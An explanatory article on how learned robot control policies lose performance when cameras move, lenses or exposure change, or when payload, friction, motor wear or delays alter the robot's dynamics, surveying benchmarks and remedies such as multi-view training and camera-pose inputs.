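# Learned robot controllers after a change of camera, dynamics or body: requalification, shadow testing and fallback

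## What is a learned robot controller, and what does the sim-to-real gap mean?

A learned robot controller, usually called a policy, is a function that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. A training algorithm fits the function, normally a neural network, to experience from a simulator or to recordings of people demonstrating a task, so engineers do not write its rules by hand. Such policies control four-legged robots walking over rough ground and robot arms that pick up and assemble objects, and they have beaten human champions at drone racing.

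Developers test a policy on one machine, with its cameras in certain positions, its motors in a certain state of wear and a certain gripper on its arm. In service, somebody may knock a camera, a gearbox may loosen, or a technician may fit a different gripper. The software is still the same, but the old test results may no longer apply. Operators can test the controller again (requalification), run a candidate controller on live sensor data while another controller or a person controls the robot (shadow testing), and keep a simpler fallback controller ready to take over. How much of this a change calls for depends a good deal on how the policy learned its task and from what data.

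### Observation, action, new state

A policy works in a loop. It receives an observation and outputs an action. The robot carries out the action, which changes the state of the robot and its surroundings, and the sensors then produce the next observation. In *SPACE*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026) describe a typical arm. Its observation consists of the gripper's position and orientation, a camera image and a written instruction. Its action is a command to the arm's own low-level controller, for example to shift the gripper a few millimetres in some direction.

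Low-level controllers track commands imperfectly, and an arm often moves less than commanded, so the command has to exceed the intended motion by an amount that varies from arm to arm. A policy that outputs commands has therefore learned the tracking error of whichever arm produced its training data.

Small errors can grow because the loop feeds each result back into the next observation. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) cites a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell for policies that imitate an expert. If such a policy errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert would meet, then over a task of T steps it can do worse than the expert by an amount that grows in proportion to T²ε. An early error can put the robot in a situation that no demonstration covered, and it may then perform worse on all the remaining steps.

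### Three kinds of policy

Locomotion policies for legged robots mostly come from reinforcement learning in simulation. A simulated robot tries actions, a reward function scores the outcome, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total score. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), one graphics card ran 4,096 simulated environments at once, and the resulting policy controlled a Unitree Go1, a small commercial quadruped, as it walked, without further training on the real robot.

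Camera-based policies for arms more often learn from demonstrations. A person steers the robot through the task many times, and the algorithm then fits the policy π, with weights θ, so that it gives high probability to the action $a_t$ that the person chose on each observation $o_t$:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\right]$$

This is behaviour cloning. It needs no reward function and no simulator.

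A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a large model already trained on images and text, and adds a component that generates robot actions. *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA as a function that takes an instruction, camera images and joint readings and returns a short sequence of future actions. The paper also identifies a weakness that matters once hardware changes, which is that most VLAs have little or no memory. A model that has just missed a grasp therefore has no record of the miss and tends to repeat it.

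Most of the data behind the last two kinds come from the physical world. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, reports that VLA training sets grew from 130,000 recorded episodes for the early model RT-1 to about 10,000 hours for π0 and about 20,000 hours for LingBot-VLA. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) uses more than 100,000 hours that people recorded with handheld grippers, so the contacts were real although no robot was present, and adds about 10,000 hours drawn largely from robots. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports using simulation as well, but the more than 8 million trajectories from its own simulation pipeline make up only 3.7 percent of the training mixture.

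*Physical AI* describes an exception. A model with the π0 architecture, pretrained only on the 630,000 simulated trajectories of InternData-A1, matched the official π0, which was pretrained largely on data from real robots. According to the monograph, such results are strongest in tasks where success depends on geometry, such as grasping, and weaker where it depends on contact forces.

Many arm policies are trained without a simulator, so simulator errors don't affect them. When a technician replaces the gripper on such a robot, the policy moves from one real setting to another. "Sim-to-real gap" is therefore the wrong name for the problem, although the same mathematics describes it.

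### The gap in formulas

In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) distinguish two quantities that people often confuse: the reality gap, which is a difference between two environments, and the performance gap, which is a difference in how well one policy performs in them.

Two models describe each environment. The transition model $T(\cdot \mid s,a)$ gives the probabilities of the next state when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$; friction, masses and motors all enter here. The observation model $O(\cdot \mid s)$ gives the probabilities of the sensor readings in state $s$, and so covers lenses, camera mounts and noise. With $\mathcal{M}_s$ for the simulated environment and $\mathcal{M}_r$ for the real one, the two main parts of the reality gap are

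$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{M}_r}\left[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\right]$$

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \mathcal{S}_r}\left[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]$$

where $D$ is some measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In words: take the states and actions that occur on the real robot, compare what the simulator predicts with what happens, and average the discrepancy. The average runs over situations that actually arise, so an error in simulated ice costs nothing on a robot that never leaves a carpeted office.

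For the performance gap, let $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy π in environment $\mathcal{M}$, that is, the average over many runs of the summed rewards, with a factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

$$J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right], \qquad G_{\text{perf}} = \left|J_{\mathcal{M}_s}(\pi) - J_{\mathcal{M}_r}(\pi)\right|$$

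If the reward is 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise, and later rewards are not discounted, the return is the success rate. A policy that succeeds in 95 percent of simulated trials and 80 percent of real ones then has a performance gap of 0.15.

The absolute value doesn't show the direction of the error. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) uses the signed difference, simulated score minus real score, which shows whether the simulator overestimated the policy's performance. Under either definition, a policy that fails both in simulation and on the real robot has a gap of zero, so a good policy needs a high real return as well as a small gap.

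Some differences do not fit neatly into the two divergences. Aljalbout and colleagues list the safety stops and communication delays that real robots have and simulators usually lack. *Physical AI* adds two more differences. Starting conditions and tasks may not match, so the robot meets objects or layouts absent from training. Objectives may also not match. For example, a simulated insertion may count as a success because the plug reached the right depth, although the plug would not hold in a real socket.

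### Why an imperfect simulator can be good enough, and why it can mislead

No simulator reproduces friction, sensor noise and delay exactly, and Aljalbout and colleagues argue that an exact match isn't necessary. To transfer to a real robot, a policy must tolerate the differences. A walking policy that corrects its balance from each new sensor reading can compensate for some error in the assumed friction, much as it would recover from a push.

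Simulators also predict some movements better than others, and learning methods can use this. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (2018) describes methods based on the observation that physics engines predict slow, statically stable gaits well and highly dynamic gaits badly. These methods use a few real trials to learn which behaviours the simulator predicts well, and search only among those. A walking quadruped needed about 10 trials on the physical robot, and a six-legged robot with a damaged leg needed 25. However, the search can only find behaviour that looks much the same in simulation and reality, which rules out the fast gaits.

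Variation in training can matter more than how faithfully a simulation copies the real scene. *Physical AI* reports an experiment in which Dai and colleagues tested manipulation policies in a real scene. Policies trained in one faithful digital copy of the scene succeeded 25 percent of the time, while policies trained across a set of looser imitations, which kept the layout and the ways of grasping or opening things, succeeded 90 percent of the time.

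Optimising a policy in simulation favours behaviour that the simulator overrates. A policy's simulated return is its real return plus an error, $J_{\mathcal{M}_s}(\pi) = J_{\mathcal{M}_r}(\pi) + e(\pi)$. Training maximises this sum, which a large error can raise as much as a large real return. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting optimism the simulation optimization bias, and warn that policies which exploit a flawed physics model can damage the real robot. The flaws can be as crude as simulated objects that pass slightly into each other, or contacts that stick where real ones slide. *Physical AI* recommends a quick check, replaying successful runs with a smaller time step or perturbed contact settings and discarding any that then fail.

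A simulator can predict motion better on average and still produce worse controllers. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined a neural-network simulator of the quadruped ANYmal D. Every fine-tuned copy predicted the robot's motion better than the released version, both one and eight steps ahead, but most of the copies produced worse walking policies. The auditors say they do not know why. One clue is that the failed policies moved 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than the original developers' policy did, into a region where accuracy on recorded motions is a poor guide to the simulator's accuracy. Another is that simulators trained on a recording with no falls almost never predicted a fall.

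### The standard recipe

Aljalbout and colleagues describe a series of steps that most simulation-trained policies go through in some form. The first is to model everything relevant to the task: the robot's links and joints, its sensors, the objects and the ground.

Next comes system identification, in which engineers estimate the model's parameters from measurements on the real robot. *Physical AI* expresses it as Bayesian inference. With ξ for the parameters (masses, friction coefficients, delays) and $\mathcal{D}_r$ for the recorded real motions,

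$$p(\xi \mid \mathcal{D}_r) \propto p(\mathcal{D}_r \mid \xi)\, p(\xi)$$

The estimate starts from the datasheet values, then gives more probability to parameters that reproduce the recordings. The data often fit more than one explanation. For example, a block that resists a push may be heavy, rough or both. Slow movements through free air also reveal little about how fast a motor can respond. In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, which draws on work on the Apollo humanoid, Morgenstein (2026) notes that parameters fitted for one simulator may not suit another, and that a very faithful model can hamper learning because it imposes the real robot's constraints on early exploration.

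Domain randomization deals with the uncertainty that remains. Training no longer uses a single set of parameters; it draws them from a distribution $p(\xi)$ and maximises the average return over the draws:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[J(\pi_\theta;\xi)\right]$$

For the Go1, the developers varied foot friction, body mass and several other quantities by 5 to 20 percent around their initial values, and pushed the simulated robot at random moments. Developers have to judge how wide to make these ranges. If the ranges are too narrow, the real robot's values may fall outside them, and if they are too broad, the policy becomes overcautious. For a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube, OpenAI automated this choice by widening each range whenever the policy performed well enough on the current one. Even so, the hand solved the hardest scrambles in only two of ten trials.

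Engineers then train the policy, usually on thousands of simulated robots in parallel, test it on the hardware, and use the results to correct the simulator. *Physical AI* illustrates the last step with mobile robots that open office drawers. At one site the robots' pulls stall, though the same pulls work in simulation. The engineers take measurements with a force-sensing gripper and find a soft-close damper that the simulated drawer lacked. They add the damper to the simulation, retrain the policy, and test it again on drawers they had not used to fit the simulator.

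Developers often call the outcome "zero-shot" transfer, meaning that the policy was not trained on the real robot. They usually still use real data somewhere in the process. The Go1 team, for example, recorded joint movements from a deployed policy to train a network that imitates the motors, and had serious transfer problems before adding it. The policy is therefore fitted to the robot as it was when the measurements were taken.

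### The gap at first deployment and the gap that opens later

Everything in the recipe concerns the step from training to the first real robot. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) names a further source of mismatch, the wear that alters a robot's dynamics over time. Zhang and colleagues give later change a compact form,

$$H_{\text{test}} = H_{\text{train}} + \delta$$

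where $H$ stands for the hardware configuration and δ for the shift. If $\mathcal{M}_r$ is the real robot on which the policy passed its tests and $\mathcal{M}_r'$ the same robot after the change, the loss is $J_{\mathcal{M}_r}(\pi) - J_{\mathcal{M}_r'}(\pi)$. No simulator appears in it.

Small hardware errors can sharply reduce a learned policy's success. Zhang and colleagues took policies for four precise two-armed or dexterous tasks, such as capping a marker, and added small constant errors to the joints. Average success was 88.8 percent on the unaltered hardware. It fell to 7.5 percent when the joints settled slightly away from the commanded positions, and to 5.0 percent when the joint encoders, the sensors that measure angles, had a false zero. Each figure allows up to six attempts per episode. The encoder error is harder to detect because the arm misses its target by the same amount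 that the encoder misreports, in the opposite direction. The reading therefore matches the command, and only the camera images can reveal the fault. The tasks needed precise grasps and the experimenters chose the size of the errors, so the results show how sensitive such policies can be, but not how often a robot in service drifts that far.

This can happen without any part failing. Lee and colleagues trained a policy on 50 demonstrations from one Franka Research 3 arm and ran it on a second arm of the same model. Success over 50 trials fell from 98 percent to 18 percent. When they replayed one recorded set of commands, the position error was 6.3 mm on the original arm and 32.6 mm on the second. Another policy, which predicted the gripper's motion and used a brief calibration to convert that motion into commands for the new arm, still reached 84 percent success on it. In this task, therefore,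 most of the loss came from the link between command and movement, and the learned way of handling the box still worked. *Physical Atari* (2026), which describes a platform for reinforcement learning on physical robots, also reports that performance fell when one robot body was swapped for a nominally identical one.

Developers expect a sim-to-real gap when they first deploy a controller, and they are already testing. Later changes to the robot can happen between maintenance visits, after the controller has passed its tests, and they make both the test results and the simulator fitted to the robot out of date. If the policy was trained in simulation, its randomization ranges record the masses and friction values used in training, and a modest payload may fall within them. Policies trained on demonstrations seldom have a comparable record. Their tolerance depends on how varied the recordings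 were, and usually nobody has measured it before the hardware changes.

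## What happens when the camera is moved, replaced or re-tuned?

A policy trained with one fixed camera can lose most of its success rate when somebody moves that camera, even if the robot, the objects and the task stay the same. This happens because the camera never moved relative to the robot during training, so a given spot in the image always corresponded to the same place on the table. A policy can do well on such data by learning a fixed mapping from pixels to motions.

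Suppose a camera 1 m from a can is knocked and turns by 3 degrees. The can now appears where an object about 5 cm to one side used to appear, because 1 m × tan 3° ≈ 5.2 cm. In a picture 224 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, the shift is only about 10 pixels. A policy with a fixed mapping sends the gripper about 5 cm to the side of the can. A gripper that opens to 8 cm has only 1.5 cm to spare on each side of a 5 cm wide can, so it misses the can or knocks it over.

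Policies sometimes miss by less than the full amount, because the gripper shifts in the image along with the can. A policy that has learned to close the distance between the two can correct its path as it moves. But most policies also receive joint readings, which no longer match the image as they did during training.

"A different camera" can mean several things, and the geometry helps to separate them. Each pixel $\tilde u$ records light that arrives along one ray, whose direction in the robot's coordinates is

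$$d = \frac{R\,K^{-1}\tilde u}{\|R\,K^{-1}\tilde u\|}$$

where $R$ is the camera's rotation relative to the robot's base and $K$ describes the lens and sensor, mainly the focal length and the image centre. Moving the camera changes $R$, the point from which the rays start, or both. A new lens or sensor changes $K$, and often the distortion, resolution and colour response too, even if the mount is the same. New exposure or white-balance settings leave every ray where it was and alter the brightness and colour recorded for it. Latency affects none of this; the image simply arrives later, and the policy acts on an older scene. Researchers have mostly tested changes of position and angle.

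### How much success a moved camera costs

*Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this on real hardware, using mobile robots with cameras in a movable head. The policy, trained on more than 115,000 demonstrations with the head at one angle, had to pick a named object off a counter. It succeeded in 91.7 percent of trials with nothing changed and in 45.8 percent when the head was moved to either of two new poses. The paper gives 12 trials per factor, but 45.8 percent only fits 11 successes in 24 trials, or 12 trials for each head pose. With so few trials, the underlying rate could lie anywhere from about 28 to 65 percent. New table surfaces reduced success nearly as much, to 52.8 percent, while new lighting (83.3 percent) and new backgrounds (88.9 percent) had much smaller effects.

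That policy is several years old, but later and larger models have the same weakness. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten VLA checkpoints trained on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, and changed one thing at a time. They moved the scene camera, which views the workspace from outside, up to twice as far away, moved it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or turned it in place by 2 to 10 degrees. They did not move the camera on the robot's wrist. To change the starting pose, they offset the arm's initial joint angles. The table gives success rates in percent for seven of the models.

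| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Instruction | Light | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, scene camera only | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
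| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 67.0 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 | 63.9 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |

π0 fell from 94.2 percent to 15.8 percent under the camera changes. It fell even further, to 6.6 percent, when the arm merely started from a different pose, with the camera exactly where it had been. The problem is therefore wider than the camera. Fei and colleagues also found that extra objects on the table did little harm to several models, whereas moving the target object did a lot. They conclude that the models had partly memorised where things were. A policy of that sort has trouble whenever the relation between picture, arm and target changes, whichever of the three has moved.

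Many of the camera changes in LIBERO-Plus are much larger than a knock would cause. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated results by type of change for π0.5, a successor to π0, using only the scene camera. The policy succeeded 91.1 percent of the time with the camera in its usual place. Turning the camera in place by a few degrees, the change nearest to the worked example, cut this to 45.7 percent. Moving the camera around the scene instead cut it to 13.2 percent, and changing its distance cut it to 1.1 percent.

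### Why a wrist camera helps, and what that hides

The table includes two versions of OpenVLA-OFT, one with a wrist view and one without. Under camera changes, the version with the wrist view had a 59.7 percent success rate, compared with 16.8 percent for the other. But the version without the wrist view did slightly better when the arm started from a new pose.

Models with a wrist camera do better on camera-change tests because the tests leave that camera in place. In *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested what such scores measure by blacking out one camera at a time. The world action model they used, a policy that predicts future video frames along with its actions, completed two-thirds of the camera-change tasks with the scene camera blacked out but almost none with the wrist camera blacked out. Camera changes lowered the success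 rate of one wrist-equipped model by 19 percentage points and that of its scene-only counterpart by 67.

A good camera score may therefore show only that a policy relies on a camera that stayed in place. That should reassure an operator if the external camera is the one likely to be knocked. These benchmarks offer no reassurance if a technician replaces the gripper and remounts the wrist camera slightly off. A policy that depends so heavily on its wrist view could well lose more performance from that change than from a shift of the external camera.

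### Training on more views

The cheapest remedy is a rigid mount with marks that let a technician return the camera to its old position. In simulation, Xie and colleagues found that success fell quickly as they widened the range of camera offsets from 2.5 to 7.5 cm. Training on more varied data, from 100 environments instead of 5, reduced the drop in success from every factor they tested, including the camera, from as much as 40 percentage points to under 10.

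Fei and colleagues tried this on a larger scale, fine-tuning OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 simulated demonstrations with varied cameras, lighting and layouts. Success under camera changes rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent, but the benefit carried over only weakly to new starting poses, where success rose from 21.7 to 30.3 percent.

Training on varied camera positions can also make a controller less reliable with the camera in its normal place. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus data with mixed camera positions, success under camera changes rose from 16.8 to 74.7 percent, but success with the normal camera position fell from 91.1 to 78.7 percent. They avoided that loss by rendering each recorded moment twice, once from the normal camera and once from a moved one. Ordinary training on these pairs gave 79.8 percent success under camera changes and 93.6 percent in the normal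 position.

Their main proposal adds a penalty for inconsistency. Two pictures of the same moment call for the same motion, so the model should give the same output for both. π0.5 produces an action by starting from random noise and refining it in small steps. Let $u$ be the refinement that leads to the demonstrated action, $v_0$ the model's refinement given the normal view, and $v_p$ its refinement given the moved view. In simplified form, the training loss is

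$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\left(\|v_0-u\|^2 + \|v_p-u\|^2\right) + \lambda\,\|v_p - v_0\|^2$$

Writing $\bar v$ for the average of the two outputs and $\delta$ for half their difference turns this into

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\bar v-u\|^2 + (1+4\lambda)\,\|\delta\|^2$$

The added term increases the penalty for disagreement between the views by a factor of about 2.8 in the settings that Huang and colleagues used, but it gives the model no new target.

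With this penalty term, success under camera changes reached 87.2 percent, up from 16.8 percent for the policy trained on a single view, and success with the normal camera stayed at 94.2 percent. In a control where the penalty paired views of different moments, success fell to 25.8 percent. The benefit therefore depends on matching views of the same physical situation, and general smoothing of the outputs doesn't explain it.

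The policy that scored 87.2 percent used only the scene camera, so its score isn't comparable with those of policies that also have a wrist view. Its training pairs also covered the same range of camera positions as the test. When Huang and colleagues left out parts of that range, the penalty still helped with camera distances, sideways angles and rotations beyond those in training. But at a greater height than any in the training pairs, the penalty gave worse results than ordinary training on those pairs. Their work on world action models also had mixed results, with a gain of 12.2 points at sideways angles beyond the trained range and no gain at untrained angles inside it.

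They also tested the method on a real arm with three tabletop tasks: putting a battery in a box, closing a laptop and taking headphones off a stand. Three synchronised cameras recorded the demonstrations. In 90 trials from camera positions absent from training, the policy succeeded 67 times, compared with 48 for a policy trained on the same views without the penalty. From the trained positions, the two did about equally well, with 79 and 80 successes in 90 trials. The headphones task remained difficult, and 16 of 30 attempts from the new positions failed, mostly at the final alignment before contact.

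None of these training methods needs calibration when the robot is in service, but they all need suitable recordings beforehand. The consistency method needs recordings of the same moment from several cameras, which rules out most existing datasets of real demonstrations.

### Giving the policy the camera's position

Another approach is to measure the camera's pose and pass it to the policy. In *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) attach to each pixel the ray along which its light arrived. Six numbers describe each ray, three for its direction $d$ and three for its moment $m = C \times d$, where $C$ is the camera's position. The policy then doesn't have to infer the camera's pose relative to the robot from the image.

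In simulation, adding the ray information raised success for all three kinds of policy on all six tasks, but the gains varied widely. SmolVLA, a small VLA, went from 19.6 to 54.4 percent on a lifting task, while another type of policy went from 2.0 to 2.4 percent on a difficult assembly task. Policies without the ray information inferred the camera's position from fixed features of the scene, such as the table and floor, and did worse once the experimenters varied where the robot stood on the table and where the table stood on the floor. So a policy may appear to tolerate a moved camera in the laboratory and lose that tolerance when the robot moves to another bench.

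This remedy needs calibration at deployment. On their real arm, Jiang and colleagues estimated each camera's pose from how AprilTags, a type of printed marker, appeared in its image. If the camera were knocked and nobody noticed, the policy would still receive the old pose, so the method also depends on a technician or a runtime monitor detecting the move. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists other methods that need calibration, including AnyCamVLA, which reconstructs the original view from the new one and needs the pose of both cameras.

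Li and colleagues wanted to remove that requirement. Their model, CamVLA, splits the task in two. One part predicts the gripper's motion as it would look from the camera, $\Delta p_c$, and another estimates the camera's rotation $R$ from the same image. A fixed formula then converts the motion into the robot's own coordinates:

$$\Delta p_b = R\,\Delta p_c$$

When a command describes a movement rather than a destination, the camera's position cancels out, so only an error in its estimated angle matters. Without correction, a 15-degree error would send a 20 cm movement about 5 cm off course, but the policy uses a new camera image before each new set of movements.

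On a real Franka arm, Li and colleagues moved the camera around the robot's base in 5-degree steps and compared two existing VLAs with and without their addition. Each figure is the percentage success rate over five household tasks and 300 trials.

| Model | 0° | 5° | 10° | 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 39.3 | 16.0 |
| π0 with CamVLA | 79.0 | 68.0 | 55.3 | 29.3 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 64.7 | 52.0 | 35.7 | 14.7 |
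| GR00T N1.7 with CamVLA | 80.7 | 72.3 | 53.0 | 33.0 |

CamVLA outperformed π0 at every angle, by 15.7 points with the camera in its default position and by 13.3 points at 15 degrees. Both policies lost nearly 50 points over that range. CamVLA kept a larger share of its original success, but these trials are stronger evidence that it is a better policy overall than that it tolerates a moved camera.

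Better calibration would probably not close the rest of the gap. In simulation, CamVLA averaged 51.4 percent from new viewpoints, and giving it the exact camera rotation raised this only to 52.3 percent. When the training viewpoints were 45 degrees apart instead of 15, it reached only 26.3 percent even with the exact rotation. Knowing the camera's angle does not fully make up for never having trained on how objects look from there. CamVLA needs no calibration in service, but it needs calibrated cameras during training to supply the correct rotations.

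### What released models still lose

These training methods have not solved the problem for publicly available models. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such VLAs in simulation, none of which used the camera-robust methods above. It applied 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths, with 200 trials at each strength and 93,800 trials in all. Its camera shifts are closer to real accidents than those in LIBERO-Plus, with maximums of 5 degrees and 1 cm at the mild setting, 10 degrees and 3 cm at the medium one, and 15 degrees and 5 cm at the strong one.

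π0.5 scored 97.0 percent without disturbance and 68.5, 46.0 and 31.5 percent at the three settings. GR00T N1.7 went from 95.0 to 63.0, 46.0 and 29.0 percent. The most tolerant model, TBD-VLA, went from 95.5 to 66.5, 62.5 and 49.5 percent.

The drop at the mild setting may overstate the effect of the shift, because something in the test set-up may lower scores under any disturbance. In the same benchmark, saving the images as JPEG files at quality 90, a change few people would notice, lowered π0.5's score to 74.5 percent, and mild compression lowered other models' scores by as much as 34 points. The further decline from mild to strong shifts, which was 37 points for π0.5, is better evidence of the shift's effect because both settings share the same set-up.

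Results at the strong setting also vary so much between models that one model's result is a poor guide to another's. To learn how a particular shift affects a policy, an operator has to test that policy on the robot or, with less certainty, on edited images.

### Exposure, focus and delay

A change in the room does not always greatly change the images the policy receives. Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*, tested four policies on a real SO-101, a low-cost desktop arm, in normal light and in about one-eleventh of that light. The policies put a green ball in a basket in 20 of 40 trials in normal light and 19 of 40 in low light. With so few trials, a loss of 10 percentage points remains possible, but a loss of more than 20 is unlikely.

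The small change in the recorded images explains most of this. Although the room was far darker, the front camera's picture was only 3 percent darker and the wrist camera's 19 percent. Both cameras were set to adjust their exposure automatically, which most likely made up the difference, though Cowling did not repeat the test with the exposure locked. The result is therefore little evidence of how these policies would cope with dark images, because they received hardly any. Simulators change the rendered picture directly, without automatic exposure, which may partly explain why lighting does so much damage to some models in simulation. Nora, for example, fell from 87.9 to 31.0 percent in LIBERO-Plus.

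Images can also change while the light level stays the same. In Cowling's normal-light trials, a light meter gave about the same reading as during training, yet the front camera's colours were 47 percent more saturated than in the training recordings. Reconnecting a camera can also reset its settings without warning. Cowling therefore recommends logging the settings and comparing the brightness and colour of new images with those of the training recordings. He also advises against correcting a setting after training, even if it looks wrong. His front camera's flicker filter was set for 60 Hz mains in a country that uses 50 Hz, but the policies had learned from images made with that setting, so correcting it would have introduced another change.

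There is less evidence on replacing a lens or sensor. Neither LIBERO-Plus nor LIBERO-MOR simulates swapping one camera model for another. The distance changes in LIBERO-Plus resemble a wider lens in that they make objects smaller in the image, and the blur tests in LIBERO-MOR indicate what a badly focused replacement might do. π0.5's success rate fell to 27.0 percent under moderate blur and to zero under strong blur, so poor focus can harm it more than a 15-degree turn. TBD-VLA's success rates under the same two conditions were 69.5 and 55.5 percent.

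A new camera or driver may also deliver images later than the old one. The closest test in LIBERO-MOR delays the robot's commands, which has much the same effect because the arm again acts on an outdated picture. The success rates of all seven models fell further as the delay grew from one control step to three and then five. At five steps, they were between 16 and 45 percent of their undisturbed levels.

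## What happens when weight, friction, motors or timing change?

Extra weight, a slippery floor, a worn gearbox or a hot motor changes how the robot responds to the policy's commands, whereas a moved camera changes the images the policy receives. When the response changes, the same command moves the limb less, later or less smoothly than it did in training.

On legged robots, and on many arms, the policy's command is a target angle for each joint, often sent 50 times a second. The low-level controller converts the target into torque:

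$$\tau = k_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - k_d\,\dot q$$

Here $q$ is the measured angle, $\dot q$ the joint's speed, $k_p$ the stiffness and $k_d$ the damping. The joint behaves as if a spring pulled it toward the target angle. At rest it produces torque only when it is away from the target, so a joint carrying weight settles a little below the target.

### What each change does

Suppose somebody adds a 2 kg payload to a horizontal limb, 0.5 m from a joint with a stiffness of 100 Nm/rad. The extra torque is 2 × 9.81 × 0.5 ≈ 9.8 Nm, so the joint sags by another 9.8 / 100 = 0.098 rad, or about 5.6 degrees, which lowers the payload by almost 5 cm. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (Miller, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a stiffness of 60 Nm/rad on Spot, the Boston Dynamics quadruped. At that stiffness, the same torque would move a joint by 9.4 degrees.

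During training, the policy learned to set its targets high enough to support the weight the robot was carrying. It also reads the joint angles, so it can raise its targets when a limb sags, provided that training covered such cases. Many industrial arms compensate for a payload automatically, but they rely on the mass an operator has entered. A payload also moves the centre of mass and lengthens a mobile robot's stopping distance. The payload's position matters too. In *Dynamic Adaptive Legged Locomotion Policy*, a 2025 paper on quadrupeds, an off-centre load of only 2.5 kg made a robot drift left unless the controller adapted.

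Ground friction limits how hard a foot can push sideways. The limit is the friction coefficient times the vertical force, so if the coefficient falls from 0.8 to 0.25, the foot loses more than two-thirds of its available push. A policy that learned to walk on a surface with good grip pushes too hard on the slippery surface, and the foot slips.

Gear wear adds backlash, the free play between the teeth. When the motor reverses, it turns a little way before the joint follows. Small corrections that took effect at once in training now do nothing until the motor has taken up the slack, and the joint may then overshoot. Aljalbout and colleagues list gradual drift in performance, vibration and instability among the symptoms of wear.

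Heat and low battery voltage both weaken motors. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, a drop in voltage immediately lowers a joint's maximum torque, and simulators rarely model batteries because the voltage depends on load, temperature and age. A robot with a lower maximum may walk normally and then fail at a fast movement that requires more torque. A motor that delivers less torque at every command also makes the joint softer. Gravina, Rossini and colleagues model this in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) by multiplying the torque by a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying by 0.5 doubles the sag in the example to about 11 degrees.

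Motor firmware often contains filters, rate limits and protective cut-offs that the vendor does not disclose. These alter the policy's commands before they reach the motor, and filtering usually adds delay. A firmware update can therefore change how a joint responds even if the policy and the mechanics stay the same.

A delay of $T$ seconds shifts a movement that repeats $f$ times a second by $360fT$ degrees of its cycle. A delay of 20 ms, which is one control step for a policy that runs at 50 Hz, shifts a 5 Hz movement by 360 × 5 × 0.02 = 36 degrees. Engineers call the extra lag that a control loop can tolerate its phase margin. If a loop has only 30 degrees of margin at 5 Hz, this delay makes its corrections arrive so late that they reinforce the error, and the oscillation grows. At 0.5 Hz the same delay adds only 3.6 degrees of lag, so a slow arm may show no symptoms.

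### Tests on real robots

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, tested large changes in load and friction on TRON 1, a two-legged robot of about 19 kg with point feet. Its policy had trained with added masses from −1 to 3 kg and friction coefficients from 0.4 to 1.2. The robot failed in all five trials with 15 kg on its torso and in all five on a plastic sheet coated with oil.

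A policy can keep working when a load exceeds its training range. In *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a quadruped policy trained with payloads of up to 3 kg kept a proper gait with 5 kg. The policy could adjust joint stiffness, and it stiffened the joints under the load. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), a sudden 5 kg payload typically made a quadruped fall soon after. A version that adapted during the walk lowered its trunk and kept its feet on the ground for longer, although it too sometimes failed in the hardest settings. The outcome therefore depends on the robot, the policy and how suddenly the load arrives, as well as on the load's mass.

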